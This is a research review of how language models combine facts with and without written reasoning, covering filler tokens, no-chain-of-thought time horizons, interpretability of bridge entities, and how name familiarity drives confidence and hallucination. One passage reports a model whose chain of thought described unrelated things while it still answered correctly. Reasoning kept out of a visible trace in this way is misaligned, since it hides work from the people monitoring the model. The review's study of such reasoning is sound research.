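Greenblatt (2025) had found this a month earlier on mathematics. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems when he added either filler tokens or repeats of the problem. As filler, rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable gain, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed none.

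Filler does not reliably help, even with the same model. On generated arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when the problem appeared ten times but fell to 32% with filler that counted to 100. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 13 models on arithmetic and multiplication. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most from filler, GLM-5 did not gain significantly on either task, and GPT-5.5 already scored close to 100%.

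In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models on composed questions. One question asked for the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, so the model had to recall Chandigarh before it could find the letter. Adding filler after the question raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

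These gains seem to conflict with *Ceiling of a Task*, which holds that filler lets the network do more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps, so it should help only where the work can be done in parallel. But if two hops already fit in one pass, the extra positions could still give the network more chances to find each fact and carry it to the answer. Brauer and colleagues found some support for this. When DeepSeek V3 solved chains of equations with filler, its intermediate values formed in the same order through the layers as without filler, but were spread over more positions. Filler would then make short chains more reliable without making long ones possible, which fits the finding that four-hop questions stayed near chance.

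A model can even write its own filler, meaning text that contains no reasoning steps. Kimi K2.5, when shown examples and told not to reason in words, wrote such filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on chains of equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering. The number of tokens before an answer is therefore a poor sign of whether the model worked it out in writing.

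### What newer models can do without writing

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do much more in one pass than earlier models. Two groups measured this with a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks half the time. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates that Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics without written steps is 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that the figure may be too high if some problems were in Astra's training data.

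*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 varied tests and estimates a time horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The fit on the short-answer tests gave 150 minutes, but this dropped to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That assumption is plausible, but the estimate depends mostly on it.

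A time horizon is a poor guide to confidence, because a model completes tasks of that length only half the time. With the imaginary tests included, Astra completed tasks of about 90 seconds 80% of the time, and that length is a more useful guide for someone who wants to rely on its immediate answers.

How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many hops it involves. Astra scored 100% on a lookup test with chains of up to ten hops, but this did not carry over to chains of remembered facts. In a small informal test, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the inventor who gave an airport its name, count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number, all without writing out any steps. The question had four versions, each starting one step further back in the chain than the last.

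| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The city the airport serves | 100% | 30% |
| The river that city is on | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on that river | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, born in that other city | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it estimates the chance of a right answer to that question, not to others of the same length. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, but the fall to 20% is too large for that. The last version adds only Einstein's birthplace, a very well-known fact about the most familiar name in the chain, but the extra hop made the question much harder. A person who knew the facts could work through this version in a couple of minutes, well within Astra's supposed time horizon.

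Filler still helps Astra on tasks where it has room to improve. Counting to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, but counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a test with numerical answers about strategic scheming.

### One question, two levels of confidence

Another of Greenblatt's questions asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76 and a cube has 6 faces, which makes 82, the atomic number of lead.

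Claude Opus 4.5 got the Euler question wrong in all 128 attempts when it had to answer at once. If it had a 3% chance of answering correctly each time, it would miss all 128 only about 2% of the time, so its true chance is very probably below 3%. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it got 96.8% of Greenblatt's multi-hop questions right, and more than 95% at every length up to four hops. The Euler question was not in that set, but it uses the same kinds of facts, so about 97% is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on it with reasoning.

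The same model should therefore be about 97% confident in its answer to the same question if it writes its steps and less than 3% confident if it doesn't, although its knowledge is the same in both cases. Opus 4.5 could do most of the steps without writing. When asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, it gave the right total, 168, in all 128 attempts. It evidently recalls Euler's age easily and can add it to another number in one pass, but it couldn't also use the total to look up an element in that pass.

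A success like this would mislead anyone who judges a question's difficulty by its similarity to others. The two questions both involve a famous mathematician, an atomic number and a simple sum, yet the model always gets one right and the other wrong. Without writing out any steps, across larger sets of both kinds, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but could name the element for only 7.3% of them.

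Now suppose someone asks the model how confident it is before it has written anything. Let w be the chance that it will write its steps, P₁ the chance of a right answer if it does, and P₂ the chance if it doesn't. The confidence it should report is:

wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂

For the Euler question with w = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.50. A confidence of 50% would be right on average, but any single answer will deserve either 97% or 3%. A better estimate requires information about which way the model is going to answer.

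Sometimes the prompt settles this. "Reply with one word" makes w zero in a model that doesn't reason before it replies. Often it doesn't, because many models now produce a chain of thought before their reply, and its length depends on the model and a setting. OpenAI reports that at medium reasoning effort Astra writes much shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes almost nothing or nothing. A user who sees only the reply may not be able to tell whether Astra worked the answer out in writing.

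The yes/no judgment described earlier ("Can you answer this question correctly?") is itself made in one step, because it comes from the probabilities of a single word. A model could make it by silently attempting the question or by checking that the facts look familiar, but neither method gives the right confidence both for answering at once and for answering in writing. If the model silently attempts the Euler question, it will tend to answer "no", which is right if it must answer at once but badly underconfident if it can write out the steps. If it checks whether the facts look familiar, it will answer "yes", which is right if it can write out the steps but badly overconfident otherwise.

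If a model writes out its steps before judging its confidence, it can check whether it has found the bridge entity instead of predicting whether it will. This works only if the text contains the actual steps. In an example from OpenAI, a user asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra's chain of thought described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was still correct. That question needs only a single recall, so leaving the recall out of the chain of thought did not hurt the answer. On a composed question, irrelevant text like this would leave the model no better off than answering without writing, apart from any benefit it got from the text as filler.

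### When written steps still fail

Writing out the steps solves the problem of joining facts, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. If a model writes that Tesla died at 85, it will look up element 85 and wrongly answer astatine. The chance of a correct written answer therefore can't be much higher than p, the chance of recalling every component fact, plus whatever guessing adds. But a reader can check the written age and find the mistake, which isn't possible when the model answers "astatine" straight away.

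Written reasoning also becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. If each step is right with probability s and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of n steps is right with probability sⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 8% |

The first row uses Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's single questions. At that rate, about 99% of its multi-hop answers, which needed at most about four facts, should have been right. Only 96.8% were, and the errors Greenblatt looked at appeared to be the model's own rather than faults in the questions. So a few mistakes seem to come from the chain itself, even when a strong model writes it. The drop in accuracy is much larger for a weaker model, as Qwen2.5-7B's failures on eight-fact questions showed.

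The rule underestimates the accuracy of a model that notices and corrects its mistakes as it goes, and overestimates the accuracy of one whose early mistakes make later ones more likely. Either way, confidence should fall as the number of steps grows, so a model that is 95% sure of every step in a ten-step chain should be less than 95% sure of the result.

Written steps also fail when they leave out the hard part. *Ceiling of a Task* finds that the model cannot compress serial work into a few tokens, so written reasoning that skips several dependent steps leaves the model to do them in one pass. For example, after writing "Euler died at 76 and a cube has 6 faces, so the element is", the model still has to add the numbers and look up element 82 at once. Opus 4.5 would have a better chance than with no writing, because it no longer has to recall Euler's age, but it would have to write "82"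 to make the last step a plain lookup. Frontier models usually write such steps without prompting, which may be why telling them to break a question into parts no longer helps.

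## What happens inside a model when it combines two facts

When a model answers without writing out its steps, the bridge entity has to form inside the network. Researchers with access to the model's internals can check whether and when it appears.

A model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of its input, and each layer updates these hidden states in turn. One part of the layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest works on each token separately and seems to do much of the fact recall. The model picks its next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Information never moves from a later layer to an earlier one, or from a later token to an earlier one, so a fact recalled at too late a layer or token may be of no use.

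### Following a question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. In this example, the head entity is the song "Imagine", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They drew the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and dropped any that a model could still complete without the head entity or without the words linking it to the bridge (here, "the performer of").

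To test whether a hidden state contained John Lennon, they used a technique called Patchscopes. It uses an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. The hidden state is copied in place of the placeholder, and the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the state encodes. If the description names John Lennon, the hidden state contained the bridge entity.

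The bridge first appeared in the lower layers at the word "Imagine", where the phrase "the performer of Imagine" is complete and identifies one person. The matching word in the Johansson prompt would be "born". Attention then carried the information to the last word of the prompt, "is", mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues detected this transfer in 71% to 97% of questions, depending on the model. One of their methods was to cut the connection between the two words for seven layers at a time and check whether the answer changed. The answer, Yoko Ono, appeared at "is" in higher layers.

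The table shows how often the technique found each name in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and the average layer at which the name first appeared. All the wrong answers come from questions where the model gave both component facts correctly when asked for them separately.

| Llama 3 8B | Bridge, at the end of the phrase | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
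| Wrong answers | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

The technique found the answer in only 74% of the cases where the model went on to give it, so it misses a good deal. Even so, the bridge appeared as often in the failures as in the successes. In some of the other models it was rarer in the failures, at worst appearing in 41% of failures against 56% of successes. Many failures therefore happen after the first hop has worked. Brauer and colleagues saw the same thing in DeepSeek V3. When the model gave the wrong sum of two recalled numbers, its hidden states contained both numbers but not the sum.

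### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced in much more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in for part of the network, built from 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas. For any prompt, they could then chart which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

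In the chart for this prompt, features for Dallas switch on features for Texas, and the word "capital" switches on features that favor naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features lead to "Austin". The model also has a shortcut to the answer that runs alongside this two-step path.

The chart describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the chart by suppressing features in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

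The most telling test replaced the bridge entity, Texas, with California. The researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. When they turned off the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the second hop must look up the capital of whichever state is represented. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

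This is a favorable example. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The bridge is also a place, and in SOCRATES models did far better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year.

Anthropic has since described a more general version of the Texas step. A small part of Claude's internal activity, which the company calls the J-space, holds concepts that the model can use in many ways. Once "France" is active there, the model can retrieve its capital, currency or continent. Recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space. When the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. If that result holds generally, a model can keep its knowledge of single facts while losing the ability to use them in more complex ways.

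### Hopping too late

The layer numbers for Llama 3 8B suggest why a model might fail even when it finds the bridge. The bridge entity, such as John Lennon, appeared about three layers later in the failures than in the successes, leaving fewer layers for the second hop. Those remaining layers may also lack the fact about Lennon's spouse. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" avoids this problem because the name is in the input, so every layer can use it.

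Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They ran a prompt that the model had got wrong and saved the hidden state of one word at a later layer. They then ran the prompt again with that state inserted at the same word in an earlier layer, so that the earlier layers received an input that already contained the bridge. The patch adds no outside information, so if the model had failed only because it ran out of useful layers, the second run should be able to reach the answer.

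Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word patched. In Llama 3 8B, it repaired 39% when applied at the end of the descriptive phrase and 47% at the last word.

These figures are upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. With that many attempts, some repairs will be luck, especially where the right answer was already the model's second choice and any disturbance could make it the first. Using the method to answer new questions would require knowing in advance which pair to choose, and Biran and colleagues expect written steps to work far better.

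The timing evidence is also weaker than the Llama 3 8B figures suggest. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in the failures, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. The delay probably explains some failures, but even the most generous version of the repair left between a third and two thirds of the failures uncorrected.

### Answers without a visible bridge

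Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at the last word by layer 4.2, before the first bridge, which appeared at layer 5.6.

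When an answer appears before the bridge entity, the model must have reached it without using the bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the words of the question activate likely answers directly, and that later layers pick among them. To test this, they corrupted the hidden states of particular words and measured how much this hurt the model's prediction of the right answer. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, corrupting the last few words in the early layers did more damage than corrupting the head entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. Llama 3 8B depended much more on the head entity. Models therefore seem to rely more on association when they are weaker or when questions have more hops.

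The evidence for the reversal is weak in places. On four-hop questions, GPT-J's answer came at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at 5.4, though these averages cover only 42 questions. The analysis also includes only questions that the model answered correctly. Llama 3 8B missed 59% of the four-hop questions for which it had all the component facts, so the ones it got right may include an unusually large share that it could answer by association. The SOCRATES filters are meant to remove such questions. The reversal may therefore reflect how models get hard questions right by other means more than how they combine facts.

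A model can answer even a two-hop question correctly without a visible bridge. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied a simpler technique, the logit lens, to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, again on questions it got right. The logit lens sends the hidden state at each layer straight to the network's output step and checks which words rank highest. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared first and the Spanish word after it. When it had to go from a film to its director's birth year, as from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942, no sign of the director appeared before the year.

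In 82% of examples the bridge was either clearly present or almost absent, so the model seems to use two distinct methods. The choice of method had little to do with accuracy, since the strength of the bridge signal explained only about 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks. The choice depended much more on how the model represents the words. The direct method, in which the bridge is almost absent, was common on tasks where the same shift leads from the input's representation to the answer's in every example. That relationship explained about 65% of the variation in method.

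Two features of the setup may have encouraged the direct method. The prompts gave ten examples of a film followed by a year and never mentioned directors, because Khandelwal and Pavlick did not want to steer the model towards a stepwise answer. A film's title also gives a rough idea of when its director was born, although the scoring required the exact year. The logit lens can miss information that the network stores in another form, but Patchscopes and a direct intervention on the hidden states gave similar results.

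A model that answers directly could still be right and deserve high confidence, but a check that looks for the bridge in the hidden state would wrongly flag its answer as a guess. The formula for P(correct) does cover this case, because g includes any right answer reached without composition.

### Teaching a model two new facts

Looking inside a trained model shows how it combines facts but not how it learned to. For that, researchers control the training text themselves.

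*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 693 chains of made-up facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each model trained on the individual facts of every chain, each in 30 wordings, and on two-hop questions for 450 of the chains. It was then tested on two-hop questions about the other 243, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" All four models recalled the individual facts but did no better than chance on the two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately. The two open models assigned the right answer hardly more probability than an answer taken at random from another question.

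The researchers used this setup to test whether the model fails because of where it stores its facts. If the second fact is stored in lower layers than the first, the computation has already passed those layers by the time the model finds the bridge. But if facts were scattered evenly across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the model should get at least those right. To try to enforce the right order, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only its lowest layers, up to layer 12, and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24. It still scored close to chance, although this training also weakened its recall of single facts. In another experiment, they trained the model to make the bridge appear in its hidden state at layer 10. This worked for the chains used in training but not for new ones.

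The models did better when the second fact was real. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen has Scala as her favorite programming language, then had to answer questions about her favorite language, such as the year it was released. Across 63 kinds of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If the two recalls are independent, it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions and combined them correctly in roughly 30% of those cases (0.20 / 0.64). The true figure may be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a detail of a well-known language.

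Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge has two roles. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is a word to produce. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is a word used to look something up. Training on the separate facts does nothing to make the network represent the name the same way in both roles, so the representation of Hay from the first hop may not work as a starting point for the second. This would explain why putting the facts in the right layers was not enough. Balesni and colleagues leave open why a real second fact helps. One possible reason is that Scala appears in many training sentences, sometimes by name and sometimes only by description, and learning from them brought the two representations together.

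### Practice at the second hop

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* avoids the doubts about fine-tuning by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person has six details, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For some people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For held-out people, whose friends and enemies were also held out, it contained only the single facts.

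The researchers tried nine versions of the training text, with the extra material written as ordinary sentences, database-style records, or both. Only some versions named the friend. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions for five of the nine.

| Extra material in the training text | People with combined facts | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts only | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
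| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Records that leave the friend unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and records, some naming the friend and some not | 76% | 1% |

The first version of the model answered 97% of single questions about held-out people correctly, but only 1% of the two-hop questions. In some other versions, recall for held-out people was much worse, as low as 37%, probably because the combined facts displaced some of the biographies in training. Missing facts do not explain the failure even in those versions, because a model that recalled each fact 37% of the time and always combined what it recalled would get about 0.37 × 0.37, or 14%, of the two-hop questions right.

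The 76% result is doubtful evidence of composition. The training text had already given facts like the friend's birthday for those people, so the model could have stored them as details of each person's own biography. Three-hop questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy, would reveal a general skill at combining facts, but the model got only 1% or 2% of them right, no matter whom they were about. The researchers suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

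That can't be the full explanation for large models. Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written steps, and its training text is very unlikely to have stated most of those combinations directly.

The small transformer trained by Zhang and colleagues could combine two facts that never appeared together in its training data, as long as the second fact had appeared there as the second hop of another combination. This suggests that large models may have learned to do something similar.

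Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. In their eight-layer model, the bridge had formed by layer 5. On single-hop questions, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer by then and the upper layers only had to pass it to the output, so a linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. The same kind of formula did much worse on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to look up the second fact. They learn to do that from two-hop examples, so they never learn to retrieve a fact that training presents only on its own.

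In this report's opening example, this would mean that the model uses its lower layers to recall the host when asked "Who hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics?" When the question starts from Johansson, those layers are used to find 1984, so the upper layers would have to supply the host, which they may never have learned to do.

If this account is right, letting the lower layers do both lookups should help. Zhang and colleagues built a version of their network that runs its input through the same four layers twice, so the layers that find the bridge also handle the second hop. The ordinary network had stayed near chance on combinations whose second fact had appeared only alone in training. The looped network got 97% of these right if the first fact had appeared in other combinations and 84% if it had not. With real facts in ordinary language, the looped networks got between 62% and 79% of such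 combinations right. The loop builds into the network what back-patching does by trial and error. These results support the idea that many failures happen because some layers cannot use a fact stored in other layers.

### Combining facts that are in the prompt

The training experiments so far require the model both to recall facts and to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) removes the need for recall by stating the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more sentences each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of one of these other people. The whole prompt is about 100 tokens long, and picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

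Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers trained on one trillion tokens did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%, while every other model scored within five points of chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Without the unrelated text, the same models were at least 99% accurate at reading off a birth year stated directly in the prompt.

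The prompt contains every fact, so p is close to 1 and the formula from the first section directly gives c, the rate of combining. Setting c + (1 − c)/3 equal to 0.5 gives c = 0.25. After a trillion tokens, the largest models followed the link between two people about one time in four and otherwise guessed.

These models had not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. More training does teach the skill, since both the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, and GPT-6 Astra could follow links between facts in their prompts. Allen-Zhu's result shows that ordinary web text teaches a model to combine facts only slowly, even when the model reads them correctly. He recommends mixing simple reasoning examples into the training text from early on, because the skill may be hard to learn after a model has acquired most of its knowledge.

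Knowing the facts in a question and combining them are therefore separate abilities. A model can learn the facts from plain statements. To combine them without writing out the intermediate step, it also seems to need text that uses a fact as the second step, after a first step left unstated. Fame helps much more with knowing the facts than with combining them. Johansson's birth year and the list of Olympic hosts appear many times in training data, so p is high, but sentences that depend on who hosted the Games in an unstated year are probably much rarer. This may be one reason models do so badly when the bridge is a year, and it means that c can stay low however often the names and dates in a question have appeared in training.

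## How familiar names raise a model's confidence

Reading a name thousands of times does little to raise c, the chance that a model can combine two facts, but it makes the model much more likely to answer. In models trained to decline questions they can't answer, a signal inside the network marks familiar names and suppresses the tendency to decline. The model then answers whether or not it has learned the fact the question asks for. The experiments behind this account all use questions about one name and one fact, so applying it to composed questions is an inference.

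### The recognition signal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got every detail wrong, and they dropped the rest.

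They then split the model's hidden states into features, much as in the Dallas experiment on Claude. For every feature, they checked whether it was active at the last token of each name and calculated a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8, the difference between the two. The researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score among the four was highest. This ruled out features that responded only to basketball players, for example. They found a feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction.

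The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It also responded more often to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as expected if it marks unfamiliar names.

The labels limit what such a feature can show. A player counts as known if the model gets two details right, even if it gets his birth date wrong. So even a feature that sorted these names perfectly would show only that the model knows something about the player, not whether it knows the detail in the question.

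Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behavior by putting 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline when it lacks information. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question. When they altered the network so that no layer could produce the feature, it declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced declining only slightly, but it did lead the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, an invented player, to a question the unaltered model had declined.

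The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had to add a vector about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows that the feature can control whether a model declines to answer, but not how much it does so in ordinary use.

Recognizing a name also seems to affect how the model looks up facts. To answer a question about a player, attention has to copy a fact from the player's name to the end of the question, and the model attends more to names it knows. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. A familiar name therefore makes the model more likely both to answer and to look something up, and whatever the lookup returns can become the answer.

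When asked directly, as in "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes".

### How recognition switches off declining

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examines how the model handles names. When the model was run as a plain text completer, with no assistant role, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but a sport is the kind of word that comes next in such a sentence. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of him.

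In the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features activates for any user question, so the model declines by default. A second group, which represents unfamiliar names, activates for names in general and strengthens the first. If the question is about Michael Jordan, the features that represent him activate a third group, the "known answer" features, which suppress the other two so the model can answer "basketball".

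The team tested the chart by changing the features directly. When they turned on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". In one failed test, turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the chart probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

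Claude made a mistake consistent with the chart when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not confidently name a paper. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, Claude declined to name a paper. It had recognized Karpathy's name and field, which was enough to make it answer even though it could not recall any of his papers.

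A newer model responds even more strongly to the same kind of intervention. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 about 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka subtracted the average hidden state for unfamiliar names from the average for well-known names to get a single direction for familiarity, then pushed the model's hidden states along that direction at one layer while it answered. The table shows how often the model declined to answer.

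| Athletes | Unaltered | Pushed towards familiar | Pushed towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

When pushed in the "familiar" direction, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random pushes of the same size never made it decline to answer and mostly produced nonsense, so the result is not just an effect of disturbing the network. But Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it, and applied the push at every word of the answer as well as during the question. Like the Gemma 2 experiment, this one does not show that the model's own familiarity signal normally determines whether it answers.

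Three other models, one each from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, had a similar signal, but it did not lead them to decline questions. A simple classifier reading the models' hidden states scored a real name higher than an invented one 86% to 93% of the time, but none of the three models declined once in 1,600 answers. The Qwen3 model, which has 14 billion parameters, was right most of the time about only 7 of 240 real people and places. A model like this does not decline by default, so a familiar name has no such default to switch off, and the model answers questions about invented people as readily as any others.

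### Confidence in famous wrong answers

Recognizing the name in a question helps determine whether a model answers, but the probability it gives its answer can depend more on how famous the answer is than on how famous that name is. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six older models, including GPT-3.5, who directed a film, who performed a song and in which city a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and mean confidence on wrong answers was 0.765.

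They measured an entity's fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For each question and answer, they also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both names. They then calculated the correlation between confidence and each of these three measures, holding the other two constant. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The table covers only wrong answers and gives the range across models.

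| Confidence in a wrong answer against | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention both names | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Fame of the answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Fame of the name in the question | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared alongside the name in the question. For example, a model might name a film's producer when asked for its director. The fame of the film or song had little effect on confidence. The pattern was different for players' birthplaces, perhaps because a player and a city so rarely appear in the same article that the number of shared articles is not very informative.

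Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more famous than the right ones, or more closely tied to the question. The evidence for fame is mixed. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the typical city it named had articles in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the typical correct city. It often repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct. For directors, the wrong answers were less famous, with the typical one having articles in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the typical correct director.

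### Fame against knowledge

Models also state higher confidence about more famous entities. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on 200 factual questions, half about very famous entities and half about very obscure ones, as judged by Wikipedia page views. The table compares how closely the ratings followed fame with how closely they followed knowledge, meaning whether the model had earlier answered the question correctly on its own.

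| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

In GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, confidence followed fame more closely than knowledge, while in Claude and DeepSeek V3 it followed both about equally. Turning on extended reasoning in Gemini and Claude did not change this pattern.

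The gaps are suggestive at best. The two columns use different kinds of correlation because fame is measured as a number and knowledge as a yes or no, and Jeripity Venkata gives no margin of error for the differences. Models also know more about famous things, so a model whose ratings reflected only its knowledge would still show some correlation with fame. Every prompt also included a document with a wrong answer, and some prompts told the model to rely on that document alone, so a rating of 5 could reflect trust in the document rather than in the model's own memory.

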